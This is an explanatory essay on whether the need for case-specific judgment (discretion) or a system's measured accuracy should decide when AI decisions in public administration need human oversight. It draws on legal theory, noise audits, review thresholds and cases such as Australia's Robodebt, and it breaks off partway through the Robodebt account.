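# Whether discretion, not output quality, should decide when AI needs oversight

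## What would it mean to let discretion decide when AI needs oversight?

Public bodies and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) and other software to make or prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, whose claim to investigate, and which debts the state writes off. Lawmakers have to decide when a person must take part. One approach is to require a person whenever the decision calls for judgment about the particular case, and to let a machine decide alone when it only has to apply a fixed rule. Lawyers call this room for judgment discretion, and parts of German and Finnish law already use it as the test. A rival approach is to base the requirement on the system's results: how often it errs, how consistent it is, and whether its errors fall unfairly on some groups.

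An invented benefits office shows how the two answers differ. The office runs three systems. A fee calculator uses each household's income and size to look up what it pays towards home care in a published table. A learned model, which derives its decision rule from data instead of following one a programmer wrote, scores every new claim for fraud risk based on patterns in past investigations, and claims above a cut-off go to an investigator. A language model reads letters from people who say they cannot repay money they owe the office, and recommends collecting the debt, reducing it or writing it off.

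On the discretion view, the calculator can run alone because the table sets every fee, but the letter reader needs human oversight because no table specifies how much illness or bad luck excuses a debt. The fraud score is harder to classify. The model doesn't make awards or choose penalties, but it selects some claimants for investigation, and nobody wrote a rule for selecting them.

Now suppose the office measures results and finds that the calculator overcharges one household in twenty because someone entered last year's income bands. On a thousand old letters, the letter reader matches the recommendation of a panel of senior caseworkers 97 percent of the time, while individual caseworkers match it 85 percent of the time. If output quality decided where oversight was needed, people would check the calculator first and might leave the letter reader alone. If discretion decided, they would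 check the letter reader first, however accurate it became.

### What discretion is

Most of the vocabulary for discretion comes from writing about officials and judges. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American administrative lawyer, held in *Discretionary Justice* (1969) that public officers have discretion whenever the effective limits on their power leave them "a choice among possible courses of action", including doing nothing. The police are the usual example. An officer who catches a teenager with a stolen bicycle can arrest the teenager or give a warning, and in most cases no supervisor will ever look at the choice. *Discretion and Rules* (Schneider, 1992) describes an observational study in which officers released roughly half of the people they suspected of crimes.

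Silkenat sets Davis's definition beside a more traditional one, which treats discretion as "an authority conferred by law" to act on one's own considered judgment and conscience. One applies the traditional definition by reading the statute, but the word "effective" in Davis's means one must look at what the official is free to do in practice. Silkenat thought Davis's version might describe the real breadth of a prosecutor's power more accurately.

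The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained why even a statute written to leave no choice will leave some. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a rule that no vehicle may enter the park. A motor-car is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. A dictionary will not help much, because the people who made the rule wanted quiet and never considered whether to give up a little of it for children's play. Whoever applies the rule must decide whether the toy is enough like the plain cases in the respects that matter, and for Hart that decision is in effect a choice. Hart called this feature of general language open texture. It arises because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not settled what they want in the cases they did not foresee. Rules of interpretation can reduce the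 number of doubtful cases, but they also use general words and so have doubtful cases of their own.

Hart still thought that a rule applied clearly in plain cases. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller doubted this. His example, which Schauer (2008) examines at length in *Vehicles in the Park*, was a working truck used as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that nobody can say whether a ban on vehicles in the park covers it without asking what the ban is for. If Fuller was right, a task can look purely mechanical on paper and still call for judgment when an odd case arises.

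Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, complained that people use "discretion" for quite different things. Dworkin (1967), in *The Model of Rules*, gives the example of a sergeant whose orders are to take the five most experienced soldiers on patrol. The sergeant has discretion in a weak sense: the order sets a standard, but nobody can apply it mechanically. A sergeant with orders to take any five has discretion in the strong sense, because the order supplies no standard for the choice. (Dworkin also noted another weak sense, which means only that no one can review or reverse the decision, as with an umpire's call.)

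The same distinction applies in the benefits office. If the law tells the office to write off debts that would cause "serious hardship", whoever reads the letters exercises discretion in the weak sense. If the law lets the office write off any debt it likes, the discretion is strong. A rule that reserves discretionary decisions for people will cover far more work if it includes the weak sense. Discretion in both senses can be defined as latitude to choose between permissible answers, or to judge a particular case, where the governing rules do not settle the result. Finality is not part of this definition, since a decision that nobody can appeal may still follow from a rule.

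### Rules, standards and rule-bound tasks

In a rule-bound task, the result follows from stated rules once the facts are known. The model is the legal rule in the narrow sense. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives the example of a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, where one fact, the driver's speed, triggers one result. A standard would tell drivers to go no faster than is reasonable. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is set. Lawmakers set a rule's content before people act, while a standard's content is set afterwards, when someone applies it to what a person did. Hart's example of a standard is the duty of due care in negligence law. Careful people stop, look and listen where they expect traffic, but the law cannot list in advance every situation that calls for something else, such as driving to hospital with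 a man who is bleeding to death.

Lawyers have long called acts at the rule-bound end "ministerial". The standard American definition comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *State of Mississippi v. Johnson*, from the December 1866 term. A ministerial duty leaves the officer no discretion. The court described it as "a simple, definite duty" that the law imposes once the conditions for it are "admitted or proved". One of the court's examples was a statute that required the Postmaster General to credit two contractors with whatever sum another official found due to them, which left him nothing to decide. By contrast, the court called the President's duty in the case itself, assigning generals to command military districts, executive and political.

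The phrase "admitted or proved" matters because the definition applies only once somebody has established the facts. The fraud model estimates a fact that nobody has established yet, and legal writers disagree about whether that kind of work involves discretion. Schneider counts fact-finding as something judges have discretion over. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* argues instead that doubt about a fact gives no reason to change what counts as discretion. An agency may not know whether a new employee was seventeen or nineteen, for example, but it has procedures for finding out. The fraud score looks discretionary on Schneider's usage, but on the other usage it is an estimate, and any discretion lies with the people who set the cut-off and decided to investigate based on the score.

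One part of a decision can also require discretion when another does not. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, imagines a town whose health authority must inspect fruit sellers and act if it finds rotten fruit. The law does not define "rotten", so the inspector has to judge whether the fruit qualifies, and then choose whether to close the shop, fine the owner or publish the finding in the local newspaper. Staff in the benefits office likewise have to judge what counts as "hardship", and then choose whether to collect, reduce or write off the debt. An office could automate one of these steps and leave the other to staff.

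Several of these writers doubt that any decision is purely rule-bound or purely discretionary. Schneider treats rules and discretion as ideal types and says that important legal decisions typically mix the two. Daly (2020), in *The Inevitability of Discretion and Judgement in Front-Line Decision-Making*, goes further and argues that legislative text is never clear, so front-line officials always have some judgment to exercise. *A Fresh Look at Agency "Discretion"* concludes that particular choices can be classified as discretionary or nondiscretionary, but whole agency functions cannot, because virtually all of them involve some choice. A legislature that uses discretion as the threshold for oversight therefore has to specify which step of a decision it means or how much latitude is enough.

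### Output quality, and what oversight consists of

Output quality is how accurate, consistent and fair a system's results are when scored against a benchmark or against human decision-makers. The three systems differ in how easy they are to score. The benchmark for the fee calculator is the correct table. The benchmark for the fraud model is the outcome of later investigations, though the office learns the truth mainly about the claims it chose to investigate. The nearest thing to a benchmark for the letter reader is what experienced caseworkers would have done, and they disagree with one another. A quality test requires oversight when expected error, bias or unreliability passes some threshold. The related stakes test requires oversight in proportion to the harm a wrong decision could do, so a mistaken fraud investigation would get more oversight than a mistaken write-off of a small debt.

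Oversight covers all the duties that the law or an organisation attaches to a system's use: prior approval, human review of cases, audits, giving reasons for decisions and allowing appeals. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) defines human oversight as the capacity to monitor, interpret and, when required, intervene. It lists the usual arrangements as human in the loop (a person takes part in each decision), human on the loop (a person watches and can step in) and human in command (a person controls whether and how the organisation uses the system).

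*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight by role. Its example is a system that transcribes and evaluates applicants but makes more transcription errors for some than for others. Real-time overseers can ignore the system's evaluation and assess the applicant themselves. Systemic overseers can switch the evaluation off and warn their colleagues. Compliance overseers can do the same and propose fixes for whatever is making the results unfair. In the example, all three groups are supposed to decide on interventions partly by "their own discretion", so a rule that adds overseers also adds human discretion to the process.

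Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as summarised in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that lawmakers might want a human for many different roles, and they urge regulators to design the combined system of person and machine instead of just inserting a person. A trigger such as discretion or quality determines when oversight duties begin, but not which duties they are. For the benefits office, "needs oversight" could therefore mean anything from a yearly audit to a caseworker rereading every letter.

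### The task and the system

A discretion test for oversight can apply to the task or to the system that performs it. A task-based test requires oversight when the task, as law or policy defines it, calls for case-specific judgment. A system-based test requires oversight when the system itself exercises case-specific judgment, regardless of how the task is defined. This distinction resembles the one between discretion as legal authority and Davis's notion of discretion as effective freedom.

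The two versions agree on the original fee calculator and the letter reader, but they can disagree when the office changes its software. Suppose it replaces the calculator with a language model that reads scanned payslips and works out the fee. The task is as rule-bound as before, so the task-based test requires no oversight. But some payslips show a one-off bonus, or wages that an employer paid late. If the rules don't say how to treat these, the new system will in effect decide in each case, so the system-based test would require oversight. Now suppose the office replaces the language model that handles hardship letters with a short script that writes off every debt under a fixed sum and collects the rest. The task still calls for judgment but the script exercises none, so only the task-based test would require oversight.

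The two versions also need different evidence. A lawyer can apply the task-based test by reading the statute, before anyone has bought or built a system. To apply the system-based test, somebody must examine how the system behaves and have a definition of discretion that fits learned models, which Davis, Hart and Dworkin did not supply. Research on AI training suggests that the machine's latitude can differ from what its designers wrote down. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studied the human and automated annotators who judge which of two AI answers is better, often under conflicting principles. It found that models trained on such judgments develop their own ways of interpreting and applying the principles.

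### Where the view comes from

The position combines ideas from administrative law, public administration and AI governance. It has no single founding text, and few writers hold all of its parts. The distinction between ministerial and discretionary acts comes from administrative law. Courts drew it long before computers, to decide when they could order an official to act. Research on public administration added the observation that police officers and other front-line staff exercise a great deal of judgment not described in their rule books.

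Brown (2024), in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold*, comes close to the system-based version, arguing that the law should require active human interference, constraint and oversight to prevent harm from machine judgments, and that a right to challenge a decision is no substitute. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, starts from how American law lets Congress delegate power to expert agencies. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and courts that cannot judge the technical merits of a decision can still check that the agency gave its reasons and considered the evidence. Caputo suggests similar conditions for delegating governance tasks to AI systems, with significant human direction over matters such as critical risk thresholds and autonomous weapons. Caputo singles out those matters because of their significance for human life, a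 reason closer to a stakes test than to a discretion test.

Covilla agrees that discretionary decisions need their own legal treatment but would not bar AI from them. Where the judgment consists largely of finding correlations and making predictions, Covilla would let agencies use AI, but because the decision is discretionary, they would have extra duties to take due care over the facts, give reasons and remain open to review by a court.

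## Why might discretion matter even when a system's outputs are good?

The letter reader's recommendations at the benefits office already match the senior panel's on 97 percent of hardship letters. Anyone who still wants a person to oversee it needs a reason that would hold even if its recommendations improved further. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) see the same difficulty in the courts. People often defend human judges because they catch disastrous errors of interpretation that machines miss, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this defence to "wear thin as technology evolves".

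Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several reasons why discretion might matter that don't depend on the machine making mistakes. These reasons don't all support the same version of the discretion test, and some support something other than having a person review each case.

### The power belongs to someone else

The argument from authority runs as follows:

1. A legislature or an employer has given a particular office the power to judge a kind of case.
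2. Nobody else may use that power unless whoever gave it allows this.
3. If the office adopts a system's answer without judging the case, the system has in effect used the power.
4. So the decision is unauthorised, even if the office would have reached the same one.

A retired judge who sits in the public gallery and writes a flawless judgment has not decided the case. Authority works similarly in private organisations. If a bank lets only one credit officer approve exceptions to its lending rules, a colleague who approves them has broken the bank's rules even if every borrower repays.

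Anca-Monica Ardeleanu's abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026), describes European administrative law as built on the idea that public officials and authorities make decisions. Ardeleanu thinks it is increasingly hard to maintain that officials still make the final decisions. But an algorithm cannot hold their authority either, because it has no legal standing, and a hybrid of the two emerges.

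The argument supports the task-based test because it depends on what power the statute gave and who received it. It also applies to software that exercises no judgment. The script that writes off every debt under a fixed sum replaces a power to consider hardship with a rule that the legislature never enacted. Joshua Feinzig's forthcoming article "Closing Adjudicative Discretion", introduced by Deacon (2026) in *Ad Law Reading Room*, takes up this problem for American agencies. Congress often says that an agency "may" grant a benefit or waive a requirement, and Feinzig asks whether the agency can turn that "may" into a "must".

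One objection is that legislatures often let one person exercise a power given to another. British civil servants routinely take decisions that a statute gives to a minister. Parliament could likewise allow the office to use software, and the second premise would no longer rule it out. A defender can reply that this concedes the argument, because the office would need Parliament's permission. The civil servant also answers to the minister, who answers to Parliament, so a statute that permits software would have to specify who answers for its decisions. I think the reply succeeds, but only for an office working under an existing statute. It doesn't help a legislature decide what to permit, because it establishes only that the choice is the legislature's.

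### A decision on one's own circumstances

Another argument is that when the state uses a power that depends on a claimant's circumstances, it owes the claimant a decision based on those circumstances. A learned model instead bases its answer on the claimant's resemblance to people in its training data. So even when the answer is right, the claimant has not received the decision the state owed.

In a standard example from legal philosophy, the organisers of a rodeo sell 100 tickets and then count 1,000 people in the stands. Any given spectator is 90 percent likely to have sneaked in, but most people would object if a court made one of them pay on that evidence alone, because none of it is about that particular person. In *The Death of the Legal Subject*, Geddes (2022) contrasts predictive algorithms, which get their authority from patterns in a population, with legal judgment, which has historically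 got its credibility from a careful look at the individual. Geddes considers the algorithmic approach incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

This is a different demand from consistency. Computer scientists who work on fairness call a system individually fair if it treats similar people similarly. Binns (2019) compares this with the older legal idea of individual justice and concludes that the two look alike but contradict each other. Individual fairness requires some measure of how similar two claimants are, and individual justice may depend on a fact that the measure leaves out.

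South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to people with no income. The agency that runs it checked applicants' bank accounts automatically, and one of its tests for income was whether any deposit had arrived. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that a deposit could be a temporary loan or money received for somebody else. Regulations of April 2022 moved applications entirely online and in many cases treated the automated result as definitive. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start of the programme to 5.6 million in 2022. In January 2025 the High Court struck down the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks, and the government appealed.

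The case supports a discretion test less than it first appears to. The outputs were bad, so a quality test would also have caught the problem if anyone had scored the results. Whether an applicant has an income is a question of fact, so a task-based discretion test might well have let the machine decide it. Applicants had no way to explain the deposit, which supports a right to be heard whether or not the task involves discretion.

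A serious objection to this argument is that people also judge by resemblance to earlier cases. A caseworker who believes a letter about back pain is drawing on earlier letters about back pain. If drawing on experience of other people made a decision bad, no official could make a good one. A model may also take in more facts about the claimant than a caseworker with forty letters to finish by five o'clock.

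The best reply is that a caseworker can respond to a fact that nobody anticipated. The caseworker can phone the applicant about an odd deposit and learn that it was a loan from a sister, which the bank check has no way to record. This is a good argument against relying on the bank check or a fraud score with fixed inputs. It is less convincing against the letter reader, because a language model can read about the loan and could even ask a follow-up question. Still, nobody can tell from the recommendation whether the model weighs the loan for what it means to this household or because letters that mention a sister usually ended in a write-off.

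### When there is no answer key

The 97 percent figure also has a problem. Suppose a claimant owes the office 1,800 euros because she failed to report extra hours at work. She has since quit her job to look after her father and can spare 20 euros a month. The office has to decide whether collecting the debt would cause "serious hardship".

One officer writes the debt off because repayment would take seven and a half years and the father's care already uses up nearly everything the household has. A second officer halves the debt and collects the rest over 45 months, because the claimant ignored two reminders to report her hours and other carers on similar incomes have repaid. Both officers have the facts right and give reasons the statute allows, and a tribunal would uphold either decision.

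The letter reader's recommendation of a write-off counts as correct if the first officer labelled the test letters, and as an error if the second officer did. Suppose the two officers disagree like this on 200 of 1,000 letters. A model that copies the first officer perfectly scores 100 percent against that officer's labels and 80 percent against the second officer's. A model that copies the second officer perfectly gets the reverse. The office can't tell from these scores which model is better.

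Put as an argument:

1. An accuracy score compares a system's answers with correct answers.
2. Where the law permits several answers, no single one of them is the correct answer.
3. A score in such cases therefore measures agreement with whoever wrote the labels.
4. So a high score cannot show that a system chooses well among the permissible answers.

If the office replaced two members of the senior panel, the 97 percent figure might fall to 90 percent, even if the letters and the law stayed the same.

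Eric Alston and William Lehr sort the cases that existing materials do not settle into three classes (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, 2026). In the first, social or technical change has produced facts that the law was not designed for. In the second, the facts are clear but the legal standard is too imprecise to determine how it applies to them. In the third, the decision-maker has to weigh things that have no common measure. The carer's debt belongs to the second class, because nobody can say exactly how many years of repayment make a hardship serious. It arguably belongs to the third as well, because the father's care and fairness to people who repaid have no common measure. Alston and Lehr conclude that computation cannot replace judgment where the rules rest on contested human values. Their conclusion goes further than the answer-key argument, which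 is only that a machine's score would not prove that it chose well, even if it did.

Some philosophers would reject the second premise. Dworkin argued in later work that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer. But nobody has a list of these answers, so in practice the office would still have to score the model against somebody's labels.

A more damaging objection is that the office can test whether a system's answers stay within permissible limits. Such testing is useful even in discretionary work, because it can catch what any officer would consider a mistake, such as the letter reader inventing a salary or refusing a write-off because the claimant writes poor German. But it doesn't assess the choice among permissible answers, so a model that always picked the harshest answer a tribunal would tolerate would pass every such test.

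If neither answer is better than the other, one might ask what a human officer adds. With no correct answer to check against, someone has to choose without a measurement, but that isn't by itself a reason for the person choosing to be an official. That reason, if there is one, has to come from the argument from authority. A published policy on carers' debts would also settle the choice, and in advance.

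### One way of judging, in every case

If one model reads every hardship letter, its interpretation decides every doubtful case, whereas caseworkers who read the letters differently each affect only the ones they handle.

Philosophers who have studied hiring and lending software argue that a widely used model has to meet a standard that one eccentric manager does not. An employer who turned away everybody who applied on a Tuesday would be foolish but, leaving discrimination aside, would not wrong the applicants, because employers have no general duty to pursue their own aims efficiently. The applicants could also try elsewhere. If most employers buy the same screening tool, however, most employers will reject the same people. Shutting someone out of most jobs in a field seriously damages their life, and a single firm's convenience is not enough to justify it. Buying from competing vendors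 may not solve the problem, because developers who train on the same few datasets tend to end up with models that reject the same people.

A fee table also applies to everyone, and few people object to that. But a legislature chose the table and can amend it, while a learned model may repeat choices that nobody made on purpose, so the argument fits the system-based test better than the task-based one. For example, the payslip reader, which only the system-based test covers, may treat late wages the same way for every household in the country.

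However, people normally want the state to treat them uniformly, and human decisions vary a good deal for no good reason. A fault in a single model also has to be found and fixed only once. Bonicalzi, in *A matter of justice*, accepts that AI may make the courts more uniform but argues that uniformity trades off against discretion, and that sidestepping the peculiarities of human reasoning can make justice less fair. That argument needs some account of which variation is worth keeping, since few people would want a decision to depend on which caseworker handled it.

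The philosophers recommend that firms keep several models that perform about equally well and pick one at random for each application, rather than add a human reviewer. Two letter-reading models could each match the panel on 970 letters out of 1,000 and miss a different 30, so a claimant whom one always refuses would have a chance with the other. Random selection makes sense for hiring, but a benefits office would find it hard to defend to a claimant who drew the harsher model and has no second office to apply to. There, the argument from scale better supports auditing the model's whole pattern of choices, which a reviewer who sees one letter at a time would probably never notice.

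### Should a judge be liable to be judged?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want a defence of human judgment that will hold however good machines become. They argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should themselves be vulnerable to the effects of such decisions, so that judge and judged could in some meaningful sense change places. They call this role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, and they would accept robot judges once the legal system has robot defendants. In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), they add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle.

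If this argument is right, most forms of oversight don't address the problem. An auditor who samples the letter reader's work once a year has not judged any claimant, and someone who watches the system and can step in has judged only the cases where they did. The argument requires a person to really decide each case, perhaps with a model's advice, so within its scope it supports a ban on machine judgment. That scope is less clear, but the argument is strongest where the state punishes people. It may also cover hardship waivers, because a caseworker could fall into debt one day and because forgiving a debt is at least close to mercy. It is hard to see how it would cover the fraud score, which only determines whose claim an investigator reads first.

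Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves more substantive ends, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if a judge's own exposure to the law matters because it discourages cruelty, testing a machine for harsh sentences might serve the same purpose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that self-rule is valuable in itself, and that being governed well is no substitute for being governed by one's equals. I don't see what evidence about AI systems could settle that disagreement. A lawmaker who shares Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's view has a reason, unrelated to error rates, to reserve some decisions for people.

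### Reasons and review without a human decider

The other concerns allow a compromise in which a machine decides and the office explains the decisions, keeps records and offers review. British law has moved some way in this direction. Samiul Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that it lets people subject to significant, solely automated decisions get information, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

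In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that good performance does not give anyone the right to govern. Social media platforms gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules. Abiri proposes that institutions the public already recognises, such as legislatures, adopt the rules for consequential systems and publish the rules and reasons in familiar forms. Those affected should also get a credible review by an impartial person, with known deadlines and a real remedy. Where nobody can explain each output, Abiri would accept substitutes, including published principles for the whole system and short, plain-language letters giving reasons for decisions with serious consequences.

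Recognised authorship largely answers the argument from authority. It also helps with the lack of an answer key, because a legislature can adopt a policy for carers without being able to identify the right answer in the carer's case. But legitimacy in Abiri's sense means that the people subject to a power believe someone is exercising it rightfully, and such beliefs can be easy to produce. Abiri cites research in which legal form alone, without rights guarantees or independent courts, made Chinese respondents see policies as more legitimate, even online censorship. Public acceptance of the letter reader would therefore be weak evidence that it treated claimants justly.

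Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that an agency that has to explain a model's output in ordinary legal terms may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with what produced the output, and that a language model can cite evidence that is not in the file. Caputo adds that courts cannot see into the minds of human officials either. Cox (2026) similarly doubts that the need for explanations favours human deciders, and also doubts that the promise of better decisions favours machines.

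Caputo would instead have courts check whether the agency audited its system properly. The agency would add a "Model and System Dossier" to its official record, covering the system's purpose, data, performance for different groups, the people responsible for it and a log of changes. The dossier would also state what discretion any human reviewers have and whether they use it. If the agency met the audit standards, courts would presume its technical work was reasonable, but challengers could still win by pointing to specific flaws.

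A quality score could miss a change in the grounds for a system's decisions. After retraining, a model for disability claims might approve as many people as before but rely on medical evidence where it used to rely on work history. Caputo would count a significant shift of this kind as a material change, which the agency must announce and explain, because claimants may need to present their cases differently. The performance audits are less help with the carer's debt, because they could show that the letter reader follows the senior panel reliably without showing whether the panel is too harsh on carers.

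For an individual claimant, then, much depends on the appeal and who hears it. The same model may just repeat its judgment. If an officer hears appeals instead, only those who appeal get a person's decision on their own circumstances, and everyone else gets the model's. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) found that no jurisdiction had defined such a right precisely. Whether the right begins with the first decision or only on appeal matters a great deal in practice, because a woman who looks after her father all day may never get round to appealing.

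## Why might output quality be the better trigger?

Supporters of a quality test want oversight to go where the errors are. The benefits office's fee calculator overcharges one household in twenty, but a discretion test would give nobody a reason to check it, because the calculator exercises no discretion. A household paying 40 euros a month too much is no better off if the mistake came from an outdated table rather than a caseworker's poor judgment.

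In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue that officials should compare a system with the human procedure it would replace. They say government already runs on algorithms, in officials' brains and in the procedures of legislatures, courts and agencies. In their view, these are arguably more complex and easier to abuse than the digital algorithms that critics call complex, inscrutable and prone to bias. Coglianese's report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists ways human decisions go wrong, including implicit racial and gender bias and susceptibility to overpersuasion.

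They think officials should decide case by case whether to automate, by asking whether machine learning can work for that use at all and whether it would demonstrably improve on the status quo. They say it can work only if the agency has a precise goal, enough data, and new cases that resemble the old ones. The need for a precise goal restores part of the discretion argument, because the office can say exactly what a correct fee is but has no such standard for hardship letters.

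Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this reasoning the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. They argue that machines decide fundamentally differently from people, and that bias often persists. If so, a machine could make fewer but worse mistakes than a caseworker, and comparing error rates would miss this. The office could still compare the two if it recorded how serious each mistake was and who suffered it.

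Output quality is also a less practical trigger for AI systems with many uses. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, think a regulator can reasonably hold an AI-assisted braking system to the standard test for brakes, but they expect performance tests to be harder to apply to general-purpose models. An office that uses one language model for payslips and hardship letters would have to score it separately on each.

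### How much people differ on the same case

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, collects evidence that human officials often disagree with one another, which makes the comparison matter more. The book defines noise as unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several professionals independently decide the same cases and the organisation checks how much their answers differ.

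In one audit, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 percent. The median difference was 55 percent, equivalent to one quoting $9,500 and the other $16,700. Among claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, the median difference was 43 percent.

The book also describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges sentenced the defendants in the same 16 hypothetical cases. The judges all agreed on whether to impose prison in only three cases. The average prison term was 7.0 years, and two judges chosen at random differed by 3.8 years on average.

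A noise audit is useful for discretionary work because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. It can show that a defendant's punishment depends heavily on which judge hears the case, even if nobody knows what the right sentence is. Some of the variation may be legitimate, as with the two officers who disagreed about the carer's debt, but the carer didn't choose which officer handled her case.

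The audits are good evidence against leaving judgment unstructured, though guidelines or a second reader might reduce noise as well as a machine would. But the audits measure only noise, which is one part of the error. The average squared error is the square of the bias (the average error in one direction) plus the square of the noise (the spread around that average). If caseworkers set fees that are right on average but typically 20 euros too high or too low, their average squared error is 400. A calculator that always sets fees exactly 30 euros too high has no noise, but its average squared error is 900.

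Even so, people often prefer a human decision-maker. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, say that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at reaching a specified goal, and that some people prefer humans in the abstract without clear evidence of how the two compare. The argument from authority does not claim that officials decide better, so it would be unfair for a supporter of the quality test to suspect that the discretion test merely writes this preference into law.

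### When to send a case to a person

A quality test can apply to individual cases as well as to whole systems. The usual method works like this:

1. The model gives an answer and an estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong.
2. The office estimates the loss if it is wrong.
3. The office multiplies the two to get the expected loss.
4. If the expected loss exceeds the cost of a review, a person reviews the case.

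Suppose a review costs $60 and the model has a 3 percent chance of error. If a mistake would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $150, so a person reviews the case. If a mistake would cost $1,000, the expected loss is only $30, so the model's answer stands. At that error rate, review is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than $2,000. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the case calls for judgment, so a caseworker might review a large fee taken from a published table but never see a letter about a small debt, even though the letter requires more judgment.

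This version assumes the reviewer catches every mistake. If automation bias leads the reviewer to catch only half of them, reviewing the $5,000 case prevents $75 of expected loss, which still justifies spending $60. If the reviewer catches a third, the review prevents $50 and the office would do better to skip it. Reviewers can also turn right answers into wrong ones, which lowers the benefit further.

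The calculation also needs a well-calibrated model, meaning that when it assigns a 3 percent chance of error, it is wrong about 3 percent of the time. Suppose it assigns 1 percent when the true chance is 3 percent. The expected loss on the $5,000 case then appears to be $50, so nobody reviews it. The cases that most need human review can go without it because the model is wrong about them but estimates a low chance of error.

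Good calibration on average is not enough either. Suppose three quarters of claimants have steady salaries, and the model errs on 1 percent of them. The rest do casual work, and it errs on 9 percent of them, which makes the overall error rate 3 percent. If the estimated chance of error is 3 percent for everyone, the expected loss appears to be $30 in any case where an error would cost $1,000, and none of these cases gets a review, although the true expected loss for a casual worker is $90.

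Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi tested a way to handle bad calibration in *Trust or Escalate* (2025). They had language models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. To estimate a model's confidence, they had it imitate several human annotators and checked how often the imitations agreed. They then used human-labelled examples to set a confidence threshold. Cases below the threshold went to a stronger model, and if the strongest model's confidence was also too low, the system gave no answer. On one set of comparisons where GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people, the method guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement while answering almost 80 percent of the cases, even with much cheaper models.

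A benefits office could send the one-fifth of cases left unanswered to caseworkers. But the guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones, so a change in the law or a recession could invalidate it. It also guarantees only agreement with people, so for hardship letters the office would still have to decide whose judgement the AI should match.

### Robodebt

Australia ran a much simpler system from July 2015 to November 2019, and it became the country's best-known case of harmful automation. Its purpose was to recover benefits from people who had earned more than they reported. Since 2010 the law had applied its income tests fortnight by fortnight, so recipients told Centrelink, the government's payments service, what they earned each fortnight. The tax office held figures for longer periods, typically a year. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford*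 (2026) describes it, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported:

- assumed fortnightly income = annual employment income ÷ 26
- supposed under-reporting = assumed fortnightly income − reported fortnightly income

A student might earn 2,000 Australian dollars (A$) a fortnight for half the tax year, A$26,000 in all, then stop work and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The formula averages the A$26,000 over the whole year, giving A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. The debt is the benefit the student would have lost by earning that imaginary income. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness for the later Royal Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that averaging was particularly unsuited to students because the tax year and the academic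 year don't coincide.

When the figures differed, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update their income. If they sent nothing, or too little to explain the gap, it treated the average as their real income and raised a debt. Many people struggled to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. In LSJ's *crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, a lawyer objects that averaging an annual figure cannot establish a person's income in a given fortnight.

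Before Robodebt, officers reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year by hand, according to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). At its height, the automated system sent out more notices than that in a week. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

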